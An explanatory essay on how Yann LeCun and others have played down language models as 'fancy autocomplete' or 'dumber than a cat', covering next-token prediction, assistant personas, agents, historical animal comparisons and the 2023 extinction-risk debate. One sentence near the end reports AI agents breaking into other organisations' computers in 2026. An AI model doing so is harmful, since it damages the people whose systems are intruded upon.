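# "Dumber than a cat" and "fancy autocomplete": how industry figures play down AI, and how the comparisons have held up

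## What language models do and what the two comparisons claim

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train most models further to act as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, several prominent people in the AI industry have played these systems down with two comparisons. One is that a language model is fancy autocomplete, a larger version of the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. The other is that it is less intelligent than a house cat.

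Both comparisons present an AI system as less capable, or less like a mind, than it seems. People have also used both to argue that worry about AI risk is premature. Their best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports a lecture at Columbia University in which LeCun made both points. He said that "existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat" and called training on next-word prediction "kind of a hack". These are different claims, and the difference depends on what a language model does when it runs.

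### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 handles as the three tokens "met", "aph" and "ysics". Tokens don't have to match units of meaning. The older GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which partly explains why such models had trouble with arithmetic.

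Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. They simplify the arithmetic by supposing that only four words exist. The network gives each word a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

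| Possible next word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results. For "all" that gives 3.32 out of 7.49, or 0.44. A real model does this for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands.

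Once the network has computed this table, ordinary program code picks a word from it. The code could always take the most probable word, but that tends to produce generic and repetitive text, so most services draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable words are drawn. The scores are divided by the temperature before the formula is applied, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. If the draw yields "all", the code adds that word to the phrase and the network computes a new table for "So long and thanks for all". The cycle repeats until the network produces a token that marks the end of the text. Engineers call this process autoregressive.

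Many kinds of tasks can be framed as predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a text that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". A good predictor should give a high probability to "Charles" and, once that word is added, to "Darwin". The system then has answered the question by computing only two tables of next-word probabilities, one for each word of the answer.

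The scores come from training. Raschka explains in *Next token prediction* that the text supplies both the inputs and the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. At each position, the training program takes the probability the network gave to the actual next token and uses its negative logarithm as a penalty. In the example, the penalty is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty over billions of steps.

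### Post-training and agents

After this stage, which developers call pretraining, a network can continue text but has not been trained to favor what is true or useful. If it is given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages also contain lists of questions. The next stage, post-training, rewards helpful answers or correct solutions.

Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In instruction tuning, the network still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, the training data pair each prompt with an accepted reply and a rejected one. For a textbook prompt that asks how to embezzle money, the accepted reply is a refusal and the rejected one starts to recommend fake expense reports. Training makes replies like the accepted one more probable. A common method is reinforcement learning from human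 feedback, in which people rank several responses and developers use such rankings to train a second network that scores responses. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Some tasks need no human judge, because a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof by itself, as LeCun notes in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation.

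"Predict" describes a language model less exactly after post-training. After pretraining, the 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how likely a human writer would be to continue with that word. Post-training shifts the probabilities towards whatever earned a good score, so they are no longer only estimates of what a human would write. The model still produces text in the same way, one token at a time.

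An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. If a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program, the network might write a command to run the program's tests. Software around the network runs the command and adds the result, such as an error message, to the text. The network then writes a corrected line of code and another command. At every step it is still generating the next token, as it did with "So long and thanks for", but some of the tokens now form commands that software carries out to change files or send messages.

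### A claim about mechanism and a claim about rank

Calling a language model "autocomplete" describes how it produces its output, while calling it "dumber than a cat" ranks its ability below an animal's. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A thermostat is far less capable than a cat, but it doesn't predict words. A language model that wrote a correct proof of a hard theorem would be doing something no cat can do, and it would still be doing it by next-token prediction.

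People often move straight from one claim to the other. Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* profile that sets out LeCun's reasoning: today's models are "really just predicting the next word in a text", but their enormous memory can make them seem to reason when they are only regurgitating what they were trained on. So, in LeCun's words, "You can manipulate language and not be smart". The prediction claim correctly describes the procedure, but the regurgitation claim does not follow from it. A network could assign a high probability to the right continuation of "4,817 times 236 is" because it had stored that sentence or because it had worked out the product, and both would count as prediction. Only experiments on trained networks can show which happens, and researchers have run many since 2023.

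Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a system cannot have some mental capacity merely because its operations can be described more plainly. Describing a piano as hammers striking strings does not show that it cannot produce harmony, and describing a brain as firing neurons does not show that it cannot think. To be valid, the argument also needs evidence that a system of the kind described could not have the capacity.

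How a system produces its answers still matters. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose makers had stored a suitable answer to every question that a judge might ask. Its conversation would match a person's, yet most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it only looks up answers. If language models worked like that, their exam results would mean little. So "autocomplete" may be a useful warning if it means that a model retrieves stored text, but we can infer very little about a model's ability from the fact that it outputs one token at a time.

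*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in text from several models, adds a practical reason to keep the questions separate. Three models that were trained differently diverged in the experiments. All three predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain the divergence. In the study's words, it "explains a mechanism, not the finding". In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosopher Grzankowski (2024) also accepts that next-token prediction describes how engineers build and train the models, and objects only to the word "just".

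The claim about rank depends on a scale, and LeCun himself denies that a single one exists. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said that intelligence is a collection of qualities rather than one number, and that machines already beat humans at a growing number of narrow tasks. On that view, "dumber than a cat" has no definite meaning until somebody names the ability being compared. LeCun usually names it, as in the conversation with Manyika, where he says that current systems do not come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". Headlines tend to drop this qualification, which makes the claim much broader and harder to test.

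### Network, assistant or agent

Neither comparison makes clear whether it describes the trained network, which is a fixed set of parameters, or the assistant, the character whose words the network produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, so that users talk to "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a similar account, in which training produces a model that is good at predicting what this Assistant would say.

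The distinction helps explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person and said it would wear a blazer and tie. The promise is absurd as a statement about a set of parameters, but it is an ordinary thing for a human-like character to say.

Philosophers draw finer distinctions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, separate the abstract model from the hardware that runs it and from the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The instance changes during a conversation without changing the model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Which of these, if any, has a mind is an open question, but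 a sentence can be true of one and false of another.

The sentence "It cannot remember on Thursday what it was told on Monday" is true of the network. Its parameters stay frozen after training, and as Millière and Buckner observe, most architectures have no long-term memory that the system can edit. The assistant can use what a user told it earlier in the same conversation, because those words are still part of the input, but a new conversation starts without them. The sentence is false of an agent that keeps notes in a folder. If a user mentions on Monday that a supplier has changed its address, the agent can write this to a file. When the agent opens the file on Thursday, the new address enters the text from which the network predicts, even though the network's parameters haven't changed.

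LeCun makes a similar distinction about planning. He says "There's no search in a pure LLM", meaning that the network does not compare possible solutions before it produces one. He adds that some systems, "which are no longer pure LLMs", generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search. Even so, a criticism of the network alone does not automatically apply to the systems built around it.

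The autocomplete comparison best fits the network, which computes the probabilities. It is less clear what the cat comparison applies to, because a cat is a whole animal with a memory and a body. Its nearest counterpart would be an agent or a robot, so a test of a network without tools or notes is weaker evidence about the cat comparison than it may appear.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun has done as much as almost anyone to create the technology he criticises. He earned a doctorate in Paris in 1987, worked at AT&T Bell Labs, and has been a professor at New York University since 2003, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. He is best known for convolutional neural networks, which underlie much of modern image recognition. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks.

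He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, and spent five years as founding director of its AI research laboratory and seven as chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving. BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years* reports his departure alongside Meta's decision to concentrate much of its research and spending on language models. His new company, AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence), raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun therefore has a financial interest in the view that language models will fall short, just as the companies that sell them have an interest in the opposite view. The Columbia lecture shows that he held this view before he founded the company.

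He told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. At the Indian summit, he said they would at some point surpass humans, though possibly not in his lifetime.

LeCun objects partly to how the industry is pursuing human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he dismissed the industry's bet that language models will get there as "complete BS". He wants systems with a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including as a result of its own actions. AMI Labs is trying to build such systems from video and other sensor data.

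He also disputes the danger. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. However, he said at Brown that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous".

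## Where the comparisons came from, up to 2022

### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Robotics researchers ranked machines against animals decades before large language models existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, quantified the ranking by estimating how many operations a second a computer would need to do the work of a brain. He then used the falling price of computing to predict when such a computer would be affordable.

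Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood fairly well what it does. It detects edges and movement in about a million regions of the image ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so a computer needs more than a billion instructions a second to replace a retina. He scaled this up to the whole human brain by counting neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised his rough estimate tenfold to 100 trillion.

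Moravec's predicted dates also changed. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s nobody had funded such a project, and he expected a $10,000 computer to have enough power by 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s. His book *Robot* (1999) described four generations of robots that would follow from this growth in computing power.

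| Level | Expected by | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Moving around and doing simple chores |
| Mouse | 2020 | Learning from success and failure |
| Monkey | 2030 | Rehearsing actions in an internal simulation of the world |
| Human | 2040 | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec's hardware forecast was more accurate than his robot forecast. By late 2022, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could perform roughly 80 trillion operations a second, close to his figure for a human brain. He predicted that lizard-level robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010. Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners by then, but no single machine did all those chores.

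Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. LeCun's case against language models is a version of this view, since he argues that more computing power will not make up for a missing idea.

Moravec also noticed that machines don't move through the animal scale in order. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he recalls that the computers of the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks. A decade later, a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm took hours to pick up a handful of toy blocks, an easy task for a toddler, and did it unreliably. He had already written in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Other researchers named this Moravec's paradox. The cat comparison depends on the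 same idea, that a machine can outdo people at tasks they find hard while failing at tasks any animal finds easy.

### Brooks and the insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the timetable of evolution to argue in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that researchers should start with animal abilities. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while humans have had writing for only about 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to a changing world, because those abilities took most of evolution's time to develop.

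He therefore built complete robots with modest abilities and added to them in layers. The lowest layer of one early robot kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, without a detailed internal map. His six-legged robot Genghis, from 1989, could scramble over rough ground using this design.

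The gap in Brooks's argument is that engineers do not have to follow the order of evolution, in which language came after an animal's body and brain. Language models are an attempt to start with the written record, which Brooks placed last. Their success with text since 2020 counts against the idea that animal abilities must come first, but it does not show that those abilities will follow.

### IBM's cat

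In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a brain simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Their paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, describes a model with about 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion connections. The model ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led a competing brain simulation project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point with very simple equations, leaving out its branches and most of its chemistry. He thought the result was not even close to an ant's brain. Markram had a stake in the dispute, because his own project depended on the claim that such details matter.

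IBM used "cat-scale" to describe the number of parts in its simulated cortex. The simulation had no body and could not hunt or find its way home, and IBM did not claim in the paper that it could. News outlets nevertheless ran many headlines saying that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. LeCun's comparison, by contrast, is about what a system can do.

### LeCun's rats and cats

LeCun compared AI unfavorably with animals well before ChatGPT. In 2017 he told the technology site The Verge that machines beat people in particular areas but were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's science and technology podcast that the most intelligent AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat".

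LeCun used cats to explain what he meant by common sense. They don't reason much, but they know how their bodies move and how to act to get what they want. They manage this with about 800 million neurons, half as many as IBM had simulated. He suggested that researchers put aside human planning and reasoning until they could reproduce what cats do. Moravec had expected robots to simulate the world internally only once they reached the level of a monkey, while LeCun thinks cats already do this.

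Like Brooks, LeCun appealed to evolution. He said that whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals "cannot be that complicated", because it appeared within the last million years and involves less than 1% of the genome. He thought human intelligence differed from a cat's only in degree, with people better able to predict the distant future. He also thought YouTube probably held enough video for a machine to learn what a cat knows, if researchers could find the right way to train on it.

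In this conversation, LeCun treated cat-level intelligence mainly as a research goal. He called learning to fill in missing information "our best shot" and said it was unclear whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or "just cat level intelligence". He later applied the comparison more directly to chatbots, in remarks reported in Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023). Gizmodo quotes another later post, in which he says he has argued since at least 2016 that AI needs internal models of the world.

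### From phone keyboards to "autocomplete"

The "fancy autocomplete" comparison comes from a familiar product. Phones have suggested words for decades, and in 2014 Apple put a row of three suggestions above the iPhone's keyboard. OpenAI described something similar when it announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, saying the model was trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web text. Journalists made the connection explicit. In July 2020, James Vincent of The Verge called GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, an autocomplete program like the one in Google's search bar. He meant to convey surprise, and added that GPT-3 could shape the coming decade.

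Nobody has established who first added "glorified", "fancy" or "spicy" to "autocomplete". The adjectives changed it from a description of the training task into a judgement about the trained model. "Spicy autocomplete" spread widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Critics had already been collecting evidence for this judgement. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. When told that someone had put two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. He concluded that such systems could repeat knowledge but had no real sense of time, place or causality. After GPT-3 came out, Marcus co-wrote a second list. In one example, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which a thirsty person with a cold drinks a glass of cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

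In *My Bet*, an essay from 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts from the second list. It now gave the number of trophies as three, and wrote that the drinker took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. Alexander also tried similar examples in case OpenAI had corrected the answers to Marcus's prompts by hand, and found no sign that it had.

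Alexander concluded that a larger model fixed each failure within a year or two, but his own results don't fully support this. When the prompt said that a water bottle had broken and all the water had come out, the newer model's answer still had a third of a litre in the bottle. He blamed some other errors on the wording of the prompts. For example, the newer model lost track of keys left in a pub when it was continuing a story, but placed them correctly when he rewrote the prompt as a question.

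In his reply, quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" but saw no reason to think the underlying problem, a lack of models of the world, had gone away. Alexander accepted that this could be true, since someone could fix the most obvious faults of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent. But the exchange showed that a list of failures is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because most of them disappeared in a larger model of the same general kind.

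LeCun dismissed the charge that such systems are "just statistics". When Fridman put it to him, he called those discussions "kind of pointless" and said it was quite possible that intelligence is statistics of a particular kind. He also said that "the essence of intelligence is the ability to predict". He objects to language models because they are trained only on words, which he thinks carry too little information about the world, and not simply because they predict.

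### What "stochastic parrots" meant

The best-known academic version of the prediction comparison is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how they combine but without reference to meaning.

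This description rests on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can handle small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

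"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about harm. It argues that training ever larger models takes a great deal of energy and money, and that the benefits go mainly to people who are already well off. A huge collection of web text also over-represents the people who write most online. The paper cites surveys in which about two thirds of American users of Reddit, a discussion site, were men. A model trained on such text can repeat its prejudices in fluent prose, and readers tend to assume that a person meant it. The paper recommends that developers weigh the energy and money needed before they start, and that they select and document their training data carefully.

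The paper questions whether high scores on language tests demonstrate understanding, which gives some support to later uses of "stochastic parrot". But it contains no new experiments on what language models can do, does not rank them against animals, and does not predict that they will fail at mathematics or programming. It also treats fluent text without understanding as a danger, so using the phrase to mean that a system is harmless reverses the argument.

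The phrase became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. Managers asked for the paper to be withdrawn or for the Google employees' names to be removed. Gebru left in December 2020. She says that Google fired her, but the company said that she had resigned. On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke is a fair reminder that anyone who applies the label to language models has to explain what people do differently, but it does not show that people and language models work alike.

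### The object on the table

In the Fridman interview, LeCun also predicted that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Anyone can tell that it will, but he said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." Fridman suggested that people might supply such facts as a shortcut. LeCun answered that a cat knows this one without being told. When Fridman objected that evolution might have given cats this knowledge, LeCun insisted that they learn it, as people do.

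The argument depends on two claims, that no text contains the information and that a model trained on text therefore cannot learn it. Both are doubtful. Physics textbooks discuss blocks resting on moving carts, and novels describe cups that rattle when someone bumps a table. A model also doesn't need to have read the exact sentence. If it has learned from many passages that trays and carts carry along whatever rests on them, it may extend the pattern to tables.

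OpenAI's models answered LeCun's question correctly when people tried it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an example of sceptics being proved wrong, and wrote that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease a year later. ChatGPT's original model could answer the question too, and it is a fairer test of LeCun's claim because it worked only with text, while GPT-4 could also process images.

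LeCun's interview explained what happens to the object, and later models may have trained on it once it was on the web. That is a good reason to distrust a correct answer to his exact question, but it is a poor defence of his prediction, because a model that learned the fact this way would still have learned it from text. A better test is to change the details, as Alexander did with Marcus's prompts, and ask about a vase on a trolley or a sleeping dog on a rug. Models could handle simple variations like these as well.

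LeCun was wrong about this example and about the general rule he drew from it. His broader claim, that text leaves out much of what animals know about the physical world, could still be right, because writing a correct sentence about a table is no evidence that a system could carry a full cup across a room.

### What LeCun said was missing

In June 2022 LeCun proposed an alternative in his position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It lists three unsolved problems, which he had also listed for Fridman. Machines need to learn how the world works largely by watching it. They need to reason and plan in a way that fits with how neural networks learn. They also need to plan at several levels of detail, so that a decision to go to Paris leads to smaller decisions about taxis and doors.

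LeCun's favourite example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. A learner on a cliff road knows that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over, and so never has to try it. A system that learns only by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times. The central component of the system proposed in the paper is therefore a world model. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where they would lead, and a "cost" module scores the outcome. The system then adjusts the plan to improve the score before acting. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they wrote the equations of motion by hand, whereas LeCun wants machines to learn for themselves how the everyday world behaves.

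Video is much harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. If a camera turns to show more of a room, a viewer can guess that the floor continues but not where each tile ends. LeCun's proposed solution is JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network summarises the first part of a video, another summarises what comes next, and the system learns to predict the second summary from the first. The summaries can leave out unpredictable details, such as where each tile ends. Training has to prevent collapse, in which both networks produce the same summary for every video, making the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

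In the paper, LeCun argues that making language models larger will not be enough. He says that splitting everything into tokens suits text better than video, and that the models lack a way to consider several interpretations or search for the best course of action. This criticism is more precise than "autocomplete" or "dumber than a cat" because it names the parts he thinks are missing. But the paper reports no experiments, and when he published it nobody had built the complete system it describes.

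## 2023: The cat comparison becomes an argument against AI risk

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the public argument about the dangers of AI grew quickly afterwards. Later that month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, called in a one-sentence statement for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not.

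He had compared AI with animals for years, mostly to explain what researchers should try to build next. From spring 2023 he also used the comparison to argue that it was too early to fear extinction.

### Dogs, rats and toasters

On 14 June LeCun spoke at Viva Tech, a technology fair in Paris. According to CNBC's *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023), he said that an AI system could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He concluded that researchers were missing something big and had not reached "even dog intelligence". He also said that a five-month-old baby takes little notice of an object floating in the air, but a nine-month-old is surprised. Nobody knew how to give a machine this ability, he said, and machines would not reach the level of a dog or a cat until somebody did. CNBC nevertheless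 began its report by describing current systems as "barely smarter than a dog", which contradicts what he said.

He had compared AI to a rat the day before, at a Meta event for journalists. According to a BBC report reprinted by 21st Century Chronicle, he said that progress would be gradual and that researchers might one day build an AI as powerful as a rat's brain. He argued that such an AI would not take over the world, because it would still run in a data centre with an off switch.

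Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sat on Meta's board, had published a long essay against AI fears a week earlier. He wrote that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that animals have goals because they evolved to compete for survival, whereas AI is code that people build and own, so it doesn't want anything (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

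The toaster comparison is about motives, so it would apply equally to a machine far cleverer than any human. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* defines AI as teaching computers to handle knowledge "in ways similar to how people do it", a description that doesn't fit a toaster. The safety question is whether a system selects actions because they lead to some result, and a system can do that without being alive. For example, a chess program's opponent can predict many of its moves by assuming that it is trying to win.

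In July 2023, Meta released its language model Llama 2 and let almost anyone download and use it. In a BBC radio interview the next day, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, said that warnings about extinction mostly concerned models that did not exist yet. Meta's own models were "far, far, far short of that", he said, and "in many ways they're quite stupid", as reported in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023). He also said that such models work by guessing the next word in a sequence, according to the BBC's account on MyJoyOnline.

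Clegg was defending a release that Meta could not undo, because people who have downloaded a model can keep it, retrain it and connect it to other software. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, compared releasing models this way to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. That comparison greatly exaggerated the danger of Llama 2. However, Clegg's answer covered only the models Meta was releasing that summer, and Meta planned to release stronger ones.

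### What LeCun told the Senate and the Financial Times

In September, LeCun submitted written evidence to the US Senate's intelligence committee. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) compares AI with a child, who can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, rather than with an animal. He wrote that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence" and had limited ability to reason. But he also said that the success of language models had surprised people in the field, including him. He wrote that a model that learns to fill in missing words also learns to represent the meaning of a text, which is a more generous description than "autocomplete".

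LeCun did not discuss extinction in the testimony. Most of his policy argument was for letting people share AI models openly, though he accepted that this need not apply to every model. He also endorsed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had agreed with AI companies.

A month later, before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he was blunter. He told the Financial Times that "the debate on existential risk is very premature", and would be until somebody designed a machine that could "even rival a cat" at learning. He said that regulating the most advanced models now would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925. He also said that current models could not plan or really reason, and in 2024 he expanded this complaint into a list of four abilities that cats have and language models lack.

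This is a claim about learning and designs that somebody might build. Others broadened it as they repeated it. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reported that current models were "less intelligent than a cat", and a summary on a Royal Australian Air Force website used the same words. A system can learn slowly and still end up knowing a great deal, so the original claim can be true even if the broader one is false.

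### The argument in steps

LeCun did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but his remarks from 2023 fit together like this:

1. An AI system can threaten human survival only if it is at least as intelligent as a human.
2. Nobody has a design for a system that can learn even as well as a cat.
3. Nobody can work out how to make a machine safe before there is a design for it.
4. Therefore it is too early to worry about extinction, or to regulate AI research because of it.

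The conclusion also depends on timing. If researchers went from a cat-level design to a dangerous machine in two years but needed ten to make it safe, waiting for the design would be a mistake. LeCun thought there would be enough time because machines would improve gradually and people could test each version. He had made a similar point on Twitter in April, writing that without a "semi credible design" people were "discussing the sex of angels", an old expression for a pointless debate.

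### Harm without general intelligence

In a 2019 Facebook discussion, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun himself had observed that a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. He meant this as reassurance, since a simple weapon could likewise destroy a superintelligent machine. But it also means that people can't judge how dangerous something is by its general intelligence alone.

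An interviewer for The Hub, a Canadian news site, told Max Tegmark that LeCun thought current systems were equivalent to a rat's brain. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to organise the letter calling for a pause, replied that rats are smart but cannot translate English into Chinese or turn a lullaby into a sonnet, as GPT-4 can. In the BBC's report, LeCun had described rat-level AI as a future stage, so Tegmark was answering a somewhat stronger claim than LeCun had made. His point is still a reason not to rank AI and animals on a single scale. A system can be worse than a rat at navigating a maze and better than most people at languages, and its language ability may be more useful for fraud.

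Harm can also come from a system's mistakes, so a system less clever than a cat can still be harmful. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* objected that LeCun was ignoring harms that AI already caused, such as bias and disinformation. It recalled Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta took offline in November 2022 after it invented citations, which could mislead readers who believed them.

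LeCun had a better case on extinction, which is a much higher bar. Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, but he worried that once machines were smarter than people and widely available, someone would almost certainly misuse them. LeCun replied that "the good people" are more numerous and better funded, and so would have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. A failure there means some people see a bad post, whereas one failure to stop an engineered virus could start a pandemic, and the defenders would need months to make and distribute a vaccine even if they had the better computers.

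Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought that misuse was the only plausible route to catastrophe. She doubted that misuse could end humanity, because societies have many layers of protection against a sudden shock. Her argument is a stronger reply than the cat comparison because it addresses what an attacker would have to overcome. Judging it requires knowing how good an AI system is at biology or computer intrusion, which a comparison with a cat doesn't show. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and doing so did not require a cat's balance or understanding of falling objects.

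### How far a cat is from a human

LeCun's claim about learning was reasonable in 2023. He pointed out that no car could train itself to drive in the roughly 20 hours a teenager needs. Language models also needed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

But inefficient learning limits machines less than it limits animals. An animal has to learn to hunt quickly enough to survive, while a company can train a model on the equivalent of thousands of years of reading in a few months, before selling it. The company pays for that training run once and can then copy the result onto thousands of computers. After leaving Google, Hinton stressed that digital systems can share what they learn in a way that people cannot, and Bengio repeated the point to The Hub.

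The comparison is also a poor guide to how soon human-level AI might arrive. *AI won't destroy jobs forever, says Meta scientist* (West, 2023) reports that Hinton told the BBC chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but added, "I think they soon may be". According to LeCun, Hinton used to expect human-level AI in 50 or 100 years and now expected it in perhaps 20. LeCun said it would take years, if not decades. Both estimates allow for a wait of 20 years, so the two men were closer on timing than "not even a cat" suggests.

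LeCun's own theory of intelligence weakens his argument further. He had told Fridman in 2022 that whatever separates humans from other animals must be fairly simple, because it evolved so recently. If so, most of the difficulty lies in reaching the level of a cat. Getting from there to human level may take much less time, so a cat-level design would be a late warning. Moravec's old timetable implies the same, because a cat falls between its mouse and monkey levels, only 10 to 20 years before the human one.

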